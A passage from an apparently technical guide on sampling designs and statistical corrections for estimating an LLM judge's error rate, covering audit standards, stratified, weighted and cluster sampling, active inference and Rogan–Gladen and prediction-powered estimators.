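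IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, is less strict and lists extending the sample among the possible responses. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed said they may double the sample and accept the control if they find no further deviations. Another usually doesn't extend because it expects to find more deviations. GAO/CIGIE's position seems safer for a published error rate. An organisation can reserve the right to extend its sample, but it has to do so before checking starts and set the number of allowed errors accordingly.

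One deviation in 45 checks does not support a claim that the deviation rate is under 5%, but according to GAO/CIGIE's tables, it does support a claim of under 10% at the same confidence.

The standards also restrict what the auditor may leave out of the count. If a document is missing and no other procedure can replace the check, the item counts as a deviation. An auditor may set an error aside as an anomaly only in what IAASA calls "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work to show that it is not representative of the rest. An organisation that dismisses each wrong verdict as a one-off would break both rules in spirit and could reduce the error count in any sample to zero.

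### Picking items by hand

*Haphazard* selection means picking items without a deliberate pattern, such as by scrolling through a log and stopping here and there. Nobody knows how likely each item was to be picked, even though the selection looks random, and the confidence interval depends on those probabilities. Suppose 5% of all verdicts are wrong, but the checker unconsciously prefers short items, and only 2.5% of the verdicts they would pick are wrong. The chance that 59 checks find no errors is then 22%, instead of the 5% expected under random selection. The claim that the error rate is "under 5%, with 95% confidence" would be false even if every check was correct.

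IAASA therefore rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling. The standards still allow it for informal judgements, and GAO/CIGIE give the example of deciding whether errors in a less important area could add up to something serious. Five of the six firms in the survey permit it in tests of controls. One of the five requires a larger sample when it is used but, as with complaints, a larger sample does not remove the bias. Christensen and colleagues point out that spreadsheet software makes random selection easy. With a complete electronic log of verdicts, there is hardly ever a reason to select any other way.

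Hand-picking suspicious items still helps auditors find errors, even though they cannot project the results to the items they did not check. GAO/CIGIE allow auditors to examine every item of special concern and draw a random sample from the rest.

Taking every hundredth verdict from the log, starting at a random point, is usually acceptable, but a repeating pattern in the log can bias the sample. The AICPA guide gives the example of a payroll that lists workers in crews of ten, with the leader always in the same position. A sample of every tenth name would contain either only leaders or none. Checking all the verdicts from a few days is much worse. In the guide's example, an auditor who examines every payment from three days of the year has a sample of three days out of 250, however many payments were made on those days.

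### When some verdicts matter more than others

A simple random sample is equally likely to include a $10 invoice and a $100,000 invoice. Auditors who care about the total amount of money in error often use *monetary-unit sampling*, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so an invoice's chance is proportional to its value.

The AICPA guide works through an account of $500,000 in which the auditor can tolerate $15,000 of error. Dividing $15,000 by 3 gives a sampling interval of $5,000. The auditor picks a random dollar from the first 5,000, say the 2,000th, then adds up the items in order and examines the ones that contain the 2,000th, 7,000th and 12,000th dollars, and so on. This makes 100 selections, which always include any item of $5,000 or more.

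The 3 comes from the rule of three. If all 100 selections are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 3% of the dollars are in error, and 3% of $500,000 is $15,000. If the auditor finds errors, the 3 becomes 4.75 for one item that is entirely wrong and 6.30 for two. Two such errors among smaller items would therefore raise the upper limit to $31,500. Partial errors count in proportion. If a $100 item should have been $30, it is 70% wrong, and the best estimate is that 70% of its $5,000 interval is wrong too.

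Verdicts can differ in importance in the same way. Suppose 2,000 of the organisation's 20,000 items are final projects worth 16 points each, and the other 18,000 are exercises worth one point each. Projects then account for 64% of the 50,000 points. A simple random sample of 100 verdicts would contain about 10 projects. If the organisation instead checks the verdict behind every 500th point, it will check about 64 projects and 36 exercises. If it finds no errors, it could say that less than 3% of all points depend on wrong verdicts. Owners of exercises would learn fairly little from this, since only about 36 of the checks concern exercises.

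The weights must be based on the item itself, not on the grade the judge gave it. In accounting, the method is good at catching overstated amounts but bad at catching understated ones, because an item recorded at too low a value is too unlikely to be selected. If the organisation weighted verdicts by the number of points the judge awarded, it would never check a project that wrongly received zero.

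GAO auditors use the method when they expect errors in 10% of the sampled units or fewer, and switch to other methods above 30%. Partial errors can also cause problems. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018) criticises a version that treats every penny as a separate unit and calculates an exact binomial interval, because a medical invoice may contain several charges, only some of them wrong. The same problem arises when a judge grades several parts of one project.

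Weighted samples also allow some conclusions that do not depend on chance. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) combines its statistical limits with the lowest and highest totals that are still logically possible after each check. If the organisation checked all 2,000 projects and found every verdict right, at most 36% of the points could depend on wrong verdicts, even if every verdict on the exercises were wrong.

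### Do the intervals work when errors are rare?

Many published evaluations use a simpler interval than Clopper–Pearson: the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations. With 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a sample has no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%, even though the judge may still make errors on other items.

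That 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the formula does much worse when errors are rare. With a true error rate of 1% and 100 checks, 37% of samples contain no errors, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Overall, its interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

The problem remains when the population is small. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing benchmarks, calculated exactly how often the simple formula's interval would contain the true value for a population of 1,000 items in which nonzero outcomes were rare. The rate was 91.3% with 50 checks, 94.7% with 200 and 95.0% with 500. A deliberately cautious interval contained the true value at least 99.7% of the time in every case calculated. *CleanScore* recommends reporting both intervals, with the simple one as secondary.

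Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice and prefer the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval. They are probably right on average, but with a 1% error rate and 100 checks, the Wilson interval contains the true rate about 92% of the time and Clopper–Pearson about 98%. An organisation defending a claim of rare errors against a hostile reader should accept the extra width, because with a simple random sample, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

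### Sizing an audit of the 20,000 verdicts

Suppose the organisation wants to estimate its overall error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a planning calculation the simple formula is good enough. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin *d* gives

*n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²*

The organisation does not know *p*, so it should guess on the high side. With a guess of 10% and a margin of 0.02, it needs 865 checks, or about 830 with the finite-population correction. If it had no idea of the error rate, it would have to use 50%, which requires 2,401 checks. If the true rate is 7.1%, it should expect about 61 errors in 865 checks, which would give an exact interval of 5.4% to 9.0%.

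These figures are for estimates that use only human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human labels are needed when the estimate also uses the judge's ratings.

If the organisation only wants to show that fewer than 10% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, 29 checks might be enough. The table compares that plan with two larger ones. In all three, a judge with a true error rate of 10% has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing.

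| Checks | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 3% of verdicts are wrong | Chance of passing if 7.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 41% | 12% |
| 204 | 13 | over 99% | 41% |
| 605 | 48 | almost 100% | 81% |

The organisation's claim is true, since the judge's error rate is 7.1%, but the 29-check plan would fail to support it seven times out of eight. Even 204 random checks, as many as there were challenges, would fail more often than not. If the judge's error rate were only 3%, 204 checks would be plenty. The number of checks needed therefore depends heavily on how far the true rate is below the claimed limit. A small pilot sample, kept separate from the audit, would help the organisation choose a plan before paying for it.

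## Which verdicts should be checked?

Simple random sampling does not use what an organisation already knows about where errors are likely. Its log may record the judge's confidence in each verdict, or which items were final projects. If errors are more common in some groups of verdicts than in others, using this information can make the estimate more accurate without extra checks.

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides all the verdicts into groups, called *strata*, before checking starts, then draws a separate random sample from each stratum. Every verdict must belong to exactly one stratum, and the auditor must know how many verdicts each stratum contains.

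### Weighting the strata

Suppose the judge in the invented example reports its confidence with every verdict, and the 2,000 least confident verdicts contain 800 of the 1,420 errors. The error rate is 40% in this stratum and about 3.4% among the other 18,000 verdicts. The organisation checks 92 of the low-confidence verdicts and finds 37 wrong. It also checks 308 of the others and finds 11 wrong.

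That makes 48 errors in 400 checks, or 12%, which is much too high because the organisation checked the low-confidence verdicts more heavily. The correct estimate weights each stratum's error rate *p* by the stratum's share *W* of all verdicts:

*estimate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ = 0.1 × 40.2% + 0.9 × 3.6% = 7.2%*

With *n₁* and *n₂* checks in the two strata, the variance of this estimate is

*variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂*

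The standard error is the square root of the variance, here about 1.1 percentage points. More strata simply add more terms to both formulas.

Weighting each checked verdict separately gives the same estimate. A verdict's *inclusion probability* is its chance of entering the sample, which is 92 in 2,000 (4.6%) for a low-confidence verdict and 308 in 18,000 (1.7%) for any other. Each error found is weighted by one divided by its inclusion probability, so an error in a low-confidence verdict counts as 21.74 errors and an error in any other verdict counts as 58.44. The 48 errors add up to about 1,447, or 7.2% of the 20,000 verdicts.

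Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because each wrong verdict counts once on average. A wrong verdict with a 2% chance of selection, for example, counts as 50 errors if it is selected and as zero if it isn't. This works for any selection probabilities, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero. Complaints fail both conditions, since nobody knows how likely each owner was to complain, and owners of undeserved passes never do.

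### Dividing up 400 checks

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the verdicts, so 40 of 400 checks would go to the low-confidence stratum. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, produces the smallest possible variance for a given number of checks. It makes the number of checks in each stratum proportional to

*W × √(p(1 − p))*

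The square root is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the stratum. It is largest when half the verdicts are wrong and zero when all or none of them are. A stratum therefore gets more checks if it is larger or if its outcomes are more mixed.

The table compares several ways to allocate 400 checks in the example. The last column gives the size of a simple random sample with the same standard error.

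| Design | Checks in each stratum | Standard error (points) | Equivalent random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | no strata | 1.28 | 400 |
| By verdict, proportional | 280 passes, 120 fails | 1.27 | 406 |
| By verdict, Neyman | 244 passes, 156 fails | 1.25 | 422 |
| By confidence, equal | 200 low, 200 other | 1.21 | 450 |
| By confidence, proportional | 40 low, 360 other | 1.16 | 489 |
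| By confidence, Neyman | 92 low, 308 other | 1.07 | 581 |

Splitting the verdicts into passes and fails barely helps, because their error rates of 5% and 12% are too similar. Under proportional allocation, stratifying removes only the variance that comes from differences between the strata, which is 1.6% of the total for the split by verdict and 18% for the split by confidence.

The split by verdict is still useful to an organisation that wants a separate error rate for fails. If it checks 200 passes and 200 fails, the standard error of the overall rate is 1.28 points, the same as for a simple random sample. But the standard error of the rate among fails drops from about 3.0 points to 2.3.

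Putting too many checks on low-confidence verdicts makes the overall estimate less precise. If 300 of the 400 checks went to these verdicts, the standard error would rise to 1.67 points. The other 18,000 verdicts contain 620 errors, and the remaining 100 checks would be too few to measure that group's error rate well.

### What makes a useful stratum?

Strata improve the estimate when their error rates differ. A judge's confidence can be useful for forming strata even if it is badly *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are not right 90% of the time. This is because the auditor uses confidence only to sort the verdicts and estimates the error rates from the checks.

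Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using models that answered multiple-choice questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. On one of the two benchmarks, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by nearly 60 points. They then simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5% of the questions on the other benchmark correctly. They grouped its answers into bands of stated confidence and checked 200 answers in each audit. The typical error of the estimate was 2.46 points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation based on the true rates.

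Giving every band the same number of checks led to a typical error of 4.56 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was much worse than not stratifying. Most of the answers fell into a few bands, and equal allocation put too many checks in the nearly empty ones.

A second judge can also help find doubtful verdicts. The organisation can run it on all 20,000 items and put those on which the two judges disagree into a separate stratum. It still has to check some verdicts on which they agree, because judges can make the same mistakes, as they did with the Python comments.

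Topic and language can make good strata if the judge handles some kinds of material much better than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* finds that stratifying saves the most human reviews when a model predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. In its worked example, the model's scores account for 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 30% in another, and the most efficient design assigns fewer reviews to the first. Stratifying by language is also practical because each language needs checkers who can read it.

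When some verdicts have higher stakes than others, that is a reason to stratify even if error rates don't differ. If the final projects are a separate stratum, the organisation can decide in advance to check 100 of them, instead of the roughly 40 that a simple random sample of 400 verdicts would include.

Combining all these criteria soon produces too many strata. Three levels of confidence, five topics and four languages make 60 strata, so if the organisation can check 400 verdicts, each stratum gets fewer than seven checks on average.

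### Testing the designs on real human ratings

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these designs on sets of model answers that people had already rated in full. They hid the human ratings, revealed only those that each sampling method selected, and compared each estimate with the true average. They estimated the quality of the answers rather than a judge's error rate, but the same formulas apply to both.

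Three of their four datasets contain pairs of answers and record which one people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two LLM judges scored each pair. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the evidence each system cited supported its answer, and an existing automatic scorer had rated the same thing.

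In the comparison's standard design, the researchers sorted the items into ten bins by automatic score, drew a proportional random sample from each bin, and took the weighted average of the human ratings. In datasets with natural groups, such as types of task, they made ten bins within each group. The main tests used human labels for a quarter of the items.

Without the bins, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth) was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and nearly three times as high for one AttributedQA system. Shuffling the scores removed the bins' benefit, so the benefit came from the information in the scores.

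They then added prediction-powered correction, which adjusts the human average using the automatic scores of all the items. Even the best possible linear correction, which they could calculate only because they had every human rating, reduced the mean squared error by just a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Without score bins, a correction fitted to the sampled labels had reduced the error by 5% to 38% on the preference datasets. Sorting the items into bins by score had evidently already provided most of the benefit of using the scores.

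Unequal allocation had much larger effects. Neyman allocation requires knowing how mixed the outcomes are in each bin, which nobody knows before checking, so the researchers predicted this from the automatic scores. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems and raised it for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

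The largest increase came from overconfident scores. Almost all the scores in that system's top bin were close to 1, which implied that nearly every answer had good evidence, but people had found good evidence for only 77% of them. The allocation rule cut the bin from 25 labels to five, which made the bin's contribution to the variance about six times as large. Making the scores more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less confident reduced it in 20.

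The organisation in the invented example could make the same mistake. Suppose it correctly expects 40% of low-confidence verdicts to be wrong, but believes only 0.1% of the others are. Neyman allocation would then assign 253 checks to the low-confidence stratum and 147 to the rest. Since 3.4% of the others are actually wrong, the standard error would be 1.39 points, larger than with a simple random sample.

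### Learning from a pilot

An auditor could instead check a small pilot sample first, see which strata have mixed outcomes, and allocate the remaining checks accordingly. But pooling the pilot checks with the later ones creates a problem.

Suppose 10% of the verdicts in a stratum are wrong. An auditor checks ten at random, and checks 40 more only if the first ten include an error. About 35% of the time, the first ten include no errors, and the estimate for the stratum stays at 0%. When the first ten include more than one error, the 40 extra checks tend to bring the estimate back down toward 10%. The estimate therefore averages 7.2% instead of 10%, even though the verdicts were chosen at random and checked correctly.

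Liu and colleagues found this kind of bias to be as large as 1.83 percentage points in their tests. Their most successful version averaged the allocation learned from the pilot with the one predicted from the scores. It had a lower mean squared error than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but in only one of eight tests on the preference datasets. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. When the pilot alone determined the allocation, coverage fell as low as 75%.

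A different way of combining the labels gave unbiased estimates, but its intervals still contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, mainly because they were often too narrow. An organisation that has to defend its interval should therefore exclude the pilot checks from the final estimate if they influenced the allocation.

The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata, then taking the weighted average of the human labels. The auditor fixes the strata and the number of checks in each before any labelling starts. Five to ten strata are reasonable, and fewer may be better for a small sample. With 100 labels for HelpSteer3, ten bins in each of its four groups left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and five bins per group worked better. An organisation with relevant human labels from earlier audits can use them to test whether a more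 complicated design would do better.

Proportional allocation seems right for a first audit because it doesn't require guessing the error rates. In the invented example, its standard error is only slightly higher than Neyman allocation's, at 1.16 points instead of 1.07.

An auditor who wants to rank several systems has another reason to be cautious about score-based allocation. With 250 labels per system on AttributedQA, it estimated most systems' averages more accurately than proportional allocation did, but identified the best system slightly less often (97.2% of the time versus 99.1%).

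### Giving every item a chance

*Active sampling* gives an item a higher inclusion probability when a model is less certain about it. Zrnic and Candès (2024) proved in *Active Statistical Inference* that the best probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the model's error on items of that kind. Their method also uses the model's predictions for unchecked items. In their experiments it sometimes needed less than a fifth as many labels as a simple random sample without a model.

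The estimate can be unreliable when the judge is very confident and wrong. Suppose the judge is so sure of one wrong verdict that the sampling rule gives it a 0.01% chance of selection. If that verdict enters the sample, it counts as 10,000 errors and raises the estimated error rate by 50 percentage points, and otherwise it adds nothing. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible samples, but the estimate from any single sample could be far off.

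Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the active probabilities with equal ones. With 400 checks for 20,000 verdicts, equal probabilities would give each verdict a 2% chance of being checked. A half-and-half mixture guarantees each at least a 1% chance, so no error can count as more than 100 errors, or half a percentage point of the estimated error rate. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), which extends active sampling to statistics calculated from pairs or larger groups of items, uses the same safeguard.

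The right mix of active and uniform sampling depends on how reliable the model's confidence is. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that unreliable confidence can make active sampling less accurate than uniform sampling, which gives every item an equal chance of being checked. Their method uses early labels to estimate how large the model's errors are, and moves towards uniform sampling when that estimate looks unreliable. In tests on political bias, politeness and misinformation, it was almost never worse than either active or uniform sampling.

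When Liu and colleagues tested this improved method on AttributedQA, it beat the same method with equal sampling probabilities for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat stratified sampling, with proportional allocation across score bins, for only four. The method also controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs. An organisation that can already sort its verdicts by confidence may therefore gain little from active sampling.

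Some methods give up unbiasedness. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 random subsets of the items and calculates how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value for the full set. The average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset. The method could help a developer compare several judges quickly. It is less suitable for a published figure that is in dispute, because it relies on other models disagreeing with the judge in similar ways to people, and the usual confidence intervals for random samples do not apply.

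### Hunting for errors

An auditor who wants to find and fix as many errors as possible should select verdicts differently from one who wants to estimate the error rate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) searched nine AI benchmarks for faulty questions, using the results of 40 to 91 language models on each benchmark. If a question is sound, models that answer it correctly should also tend to do well on the others. The paper ranked questions by how badly they broke this pattern, and reviewers examined the top 50 in each benchmark.

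On the benchmark where the search worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty. The reviewers found wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and grading faults, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A Thai-speaking expert noticed that a scanner had apparently misread the numeral seven as a three in one Thai exam question.

Like the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit of programming problems, the 84% is the share of faulty questions among those picked for review, not of the whole benchmark. The 42 faulty questions are only a minimum for the benchmark. They would make up 17% of the smallest of the nine benchmarks, which has 252 questions, but 0.7% of the largest, which has 5,693. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an earlier team had marked 88 of 997 questions (about 9%) as invalid, and the reviewers of the 50 suspicious questions found 16 more.

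Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about the research, reports some of these figures inaccurately. It gives 84% as the hit rate across all nine benchmarks, but that was the highest of the nine results. It also says that up to one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's figure of about 5% is for questions in GSM8K.

An organisation can search for errors and still estimate the error rate if it treats the suspicious verdicts as a separate stratum, checks all of them, and checks a random sample of the rest. Suppose a program flags 500 of the 20,000 verdicts, and reviewers find that 400 of those are wrong. They also check a random sample of 300 of the other 19,500 and find 16 errors, which suggests about 1,040 errors in that group. The estimated total is 1,440 errors, or 7.2% of all verdicts.

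The standard error of this estimate is about 1.25 points. A simple random sample of 800 verdicts would have taken as much work and had a standard error of 0.91 points, but it would have found only about 57 errors instead of 416. Which is better depends on whether the organisation mainly wants to correct verdicts or to measure the error rate.

### When one fault spoils a batch

Errors often come in clusters. Suppose the organisation's verdicts come from 400 assignments with 50 items each, and the judge had a garbled marking scheme for 20 of them. In those 20 assignments, 60% of the verdicts are wrong, which makes 600 errors. The other 380 contain the remaining 820 errors.

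Clustering does not increase the standard error of a simple random sample of individual verdicts, which is still 1.28 points. It does increase the error when the auditor picks whole batches, or several verdicts from each of a few batches, because ten verdicts from a spoiled batch provide little more information than one.

The *design effect* measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. If the auditor picks batches at random and checks *m* verdicts in each,

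*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike verdicts in the same batch are. It is about 0 if errors are scattered at random and 1 if every batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. In this example it is about 0.2.

| Where the 400 checks go | Design effect | Standard error (points) | Equivalent random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 verdict from every batch | 0.8 | 1.1 | about 500 |
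| Simple random sample | 1 | 1.3 | 400 |
| 10 verdicts from each of 40 batches | 2.8 | 2.1 | about 140 |
| All 50 verdicts from 8 batches | 10.8 | 4.2 | about 37 |

If an auditor checks ten verdicts in each of 40 batches but uses the ordinary formula for the confidence interval, the interval will be much too narrow. An interval labelled 95% would contain the true error rate only about three quarters of the time.

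Checking one verdict from every batch, as in the first row of the table, is better than taking a simple random sample because it makes each batch a stratum. Clustering within batches then makes the estimate more precise, although it would make an estimate from only a few batches less precise. The variation within a batch can't be measured from a single check, so auditors often treat neighbouring batches as pairs when they calculate the standard error.

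Sampling by batch can still be worthwhile if starting a new batch takes a lot of time. Suppose a checker needs 30 minutes to learn the marking scheme for an assignment and then five minutes per verdict. The most efficient number of checks per batch is

*m = √((cost of starting a batch ÷ cost of one check) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)*

which is √(6 × 4), or about five. A simple random sample of 400 verdicts would involve about 250 assignments and take 160 hours. Checking five verdicts in each of 144 assignments would give the same precision in about 132 hours, even though it requires 720 checks.

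Batches are also better for discovering faults like the garbled marking scheme. One wrong verdict in a batch could be an ordinary mistake, but six out of ten would happen by chance in only about one in a million unspoiled batches, so they would point clearly to a fault. The auditor has to compare the batches, since an overall average can hide such a fault, as probably happened in Massachusetts.

Visiting enough batches is also important, because forty random batches would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 spoiled ones, while eight would have a 34% chance. If a spoiled batch turns up, the auditor should check more of it to learn how far the fault extends. Those extra checks do not belong in the estimate of the error rate, because the auditor chose them after seeing the errors.

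## How can the judge's own verdicts make a few human labels go further?

Suppose the organisation checks a random sample of 400 of its 20,000 verdicts and wants to know the true pass rate behind the 70.0% it published. It could ignore the judge and report the share of the 400 items that its human checkers passed. That estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 2.3 percentage points. The judge has also graded the other 19,600 items, and most of those verdicts are right. The 400 items that have both a verdict and a reference label, called the *calibration set*, show how the two are related. Several methods use that relationship to correct the judge's pass rate.

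### Three corrections

Rogan and Gladen published the best-known correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which points out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. A judge's pass rate has the same fault. The judge passes most of the good items and some of the bad ones, so if θ is the true pass rate and *p* is the judge's,

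*p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)*

Solving this for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

*θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In the invented example, sensitivity is 94.9% and specificity is 88.3%. Correcting the judge's 70.0% rate for these gives (0.700 + 0.883 − 1)/(0.949 + 0.883 − 1) = 70.1%, which is the true rate.

The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is the gap between how often the judge passes good items (94.9%) and how often it passes bad ones (11.7%), here about 0.83. If J is zero, the formula fails because the judge's pass rate is the same whatever the true pass rate is, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

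*Conditional calibration* starts from the verdicts instead. In the example, 95% of the items the judge passes and 12% of the items it fails should pass. The true pass rate is therefore 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 12%, which is again 70.1%. This is the weighted average used for stratified samples, with the judge's passes and fails as the strata.

The *difference estimator* needs only one number from the calibration set, the average of the reference label minus the judge's verdict. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, this difference is +1 for a wrong fail, −1 for a wrong pass and 0 for a right verdict. Over all 20,000 items the average is (720 − 700)/20,000, or +0.1 percentage points, and adding that to the judge's pass rate of 70.0% gives 70.1%. This estimator is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a family of methods that combine many predictions with a few trusted labels.

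Each correction takes something from the calibration set and assumes that it also holds for the population.

| Correction | What must be the same in both | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 94.9% and 88.3% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of passes, and of fails, that should pass | 95.0% and 12.0% |
| Difference estimator | Average of label minus verdict | +0.1 points |

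With a random sample, all of these assumptions hold apart from chance error.

### Using the complaints as a calibration set

The 204 challenged items also have both a verdict and a reference label, but they can't by themselves provide usable estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because the judge failed all of them. It passed none of the 72 that should have passed, so its estimated sensitivity is 0, and it failed all 132 that should have failed, so its estimated specificity is 1. The Rogan–Gladen formula then divides 0.7 by 0 + 1 − 1, which is zero.

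The difference estimator gives a pass rate of 105.3%, which is the judge's 70.0% plus the average gap between label and verdict (72/204, or 35.3 points). Conditional calibration can't be completed because nobody checked any of the judge's passes. Depending on how many of those passes were deserved, the pass rate could be anywhere from 10.6% to 80.6%.

At least nobody would publish a pass rate of 105%. Less extreme selection is more dangerous, because it gives wrong answers that look reasonable.

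### Verification bias

Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients who already have a suspicious test result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Men get a biopsy only if their PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about cancers in men below it. This distorts estimates of the test's sensitivity and specificity, a problem called *verification bias*.

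Whether a correction works depends on how people chose the items to check. The table shows the estimate each correction would give in the invented example, ignoring chance error. The true rate there is 70.1%.

| Items checked | Rogan–Gladen | Conditional calibration | Difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| 200 random passes and 200 random fails | 77.5% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
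| 200 items that should pass and 200 that should fail | 70.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| The 204 challenged fails | division by zero | 10.6% to 80.6% | 105.3% |

In the second row, the choice of items depends only on the verdict. Fails make up half the checks but only 30% of the population. The sample is random within each verdict, so the share of passes that are right is still about 95%, and conditional calibration works. But the estimated sensitivity is too low, at 88.8% instead of 94.9%, because the sample contains about 190 rightly passed items and 24 wrongly failed ones.

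The third row could describe a test set of answers already known to be good or bad, where selection depends only on whether an answer is actually good. The sample gives the right sensitivity and specificity, so Rogan–Gladen works. But bad answers are over-represented, so only 89% of the judge's passes in the sample are correct.

Complaints depend on both the verdict and whether the work deserved it, since only owners of failed work complain, and they do so more readily when the fail is wrong. Even if the organisation also checked a random sample of passes and correctly found 95% of them deserved, the complaints would still suggest that 35.3% of fails should have passed, and conditional calibration would return 77.1%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same limit in medicine. The estimated share of positive results that are right is unbiased if only the test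 result determines who gets the confirming test, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient. Owners likewise use what they know about their own work when they decide whether to complain.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the standard correction for when the choice of cases to check depends only on the test result. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, their method applies the proportions found among verified cases to the unverified ones. After checking 200 passes and 200 fails, the organisation would estimate that 95% of its 14,000 passes (13,300) and 12% of its 6,000 fails (720) should have passed. The estimated sensitivity is then 13,300/14,020, or 94.9%, which is correct.

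The simulation study that gives the PSA example found this remedy inadequate when there are few false negatives, which correspond to wrong passes here. Suppose the organisation checks all 6,000 fails but only 50 passes. It should expect to find two or three wrong passes, each standing for 280 among all the passes. The estimated specificity is 95.0% if it finds one and 82.5% if it finds four. About 8% of the time it will find none and conclude that the judge never passes a bad item.

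### How much precision the verdicts add

All three corrections are sound when the calibration set is random, so the choice between them depends on precision. The table gives approximate standard errors for 400 random checks in the example, and the number of human labels needed to match them without the judge.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.29 | 400 |
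| Rogan–Gladen | 1.53 | about 890 |
| Difference estimator | 1.33 | about 1,180 |
| Conditional calibration | 1.27 | about 1,290 |

This order has a theoretical explanation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large random samples, the difference estimator is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that conditional calibration, in a form that pools both sets of verdicts, is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be without further assumptions.

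The difference estimator has a weakness of its own, which is that it trusts the judge fully. A tuned version, PPI++, trusts it only as far as the labels justify:

*estimate = human pass rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the calibration set)*

Suppose the judge passed 74% of the 400 sampled items but 70% of all items. The sample probably contains too many good items, so the human pass rate should come down. The multiplier λ sets how much of the 4-point gap to subtract. Setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator, and λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. When the judge's overall pass rate is known, the best λ is the share of the judge's passes that should pass minus the share of its fails that should pass. Here that is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83, so the human pass rate should come down by 3.3 points. With this λ, the formula is equivalent to conditional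 calibration.

Tuning λ matters most when nearly everything passes. In the first section's batch where 98% of items deserved to pass, the plain difference estimator with 400 labels would be only as precise as an estimate from about 160 labels without the judge. This is because the judge makes more mistakes than there are bad items. With the best λ, about 0.26, the same 400 labels give the precision of about 510.

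### Why Rogan–Gladen can be unstable

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so when J is small, any error in the numerator becomes much larger. The estimate of J is also uncertain. Suppose a judge gets 60% of good items and 60% of bad ones right, so J is 0.2. If J is estimated from ten labels of each kind, the estimate will be zero or negative about a quarter of the time.

Chen and colleagues simulated evaluations of 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimator was considerably biased in some settings. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, its intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

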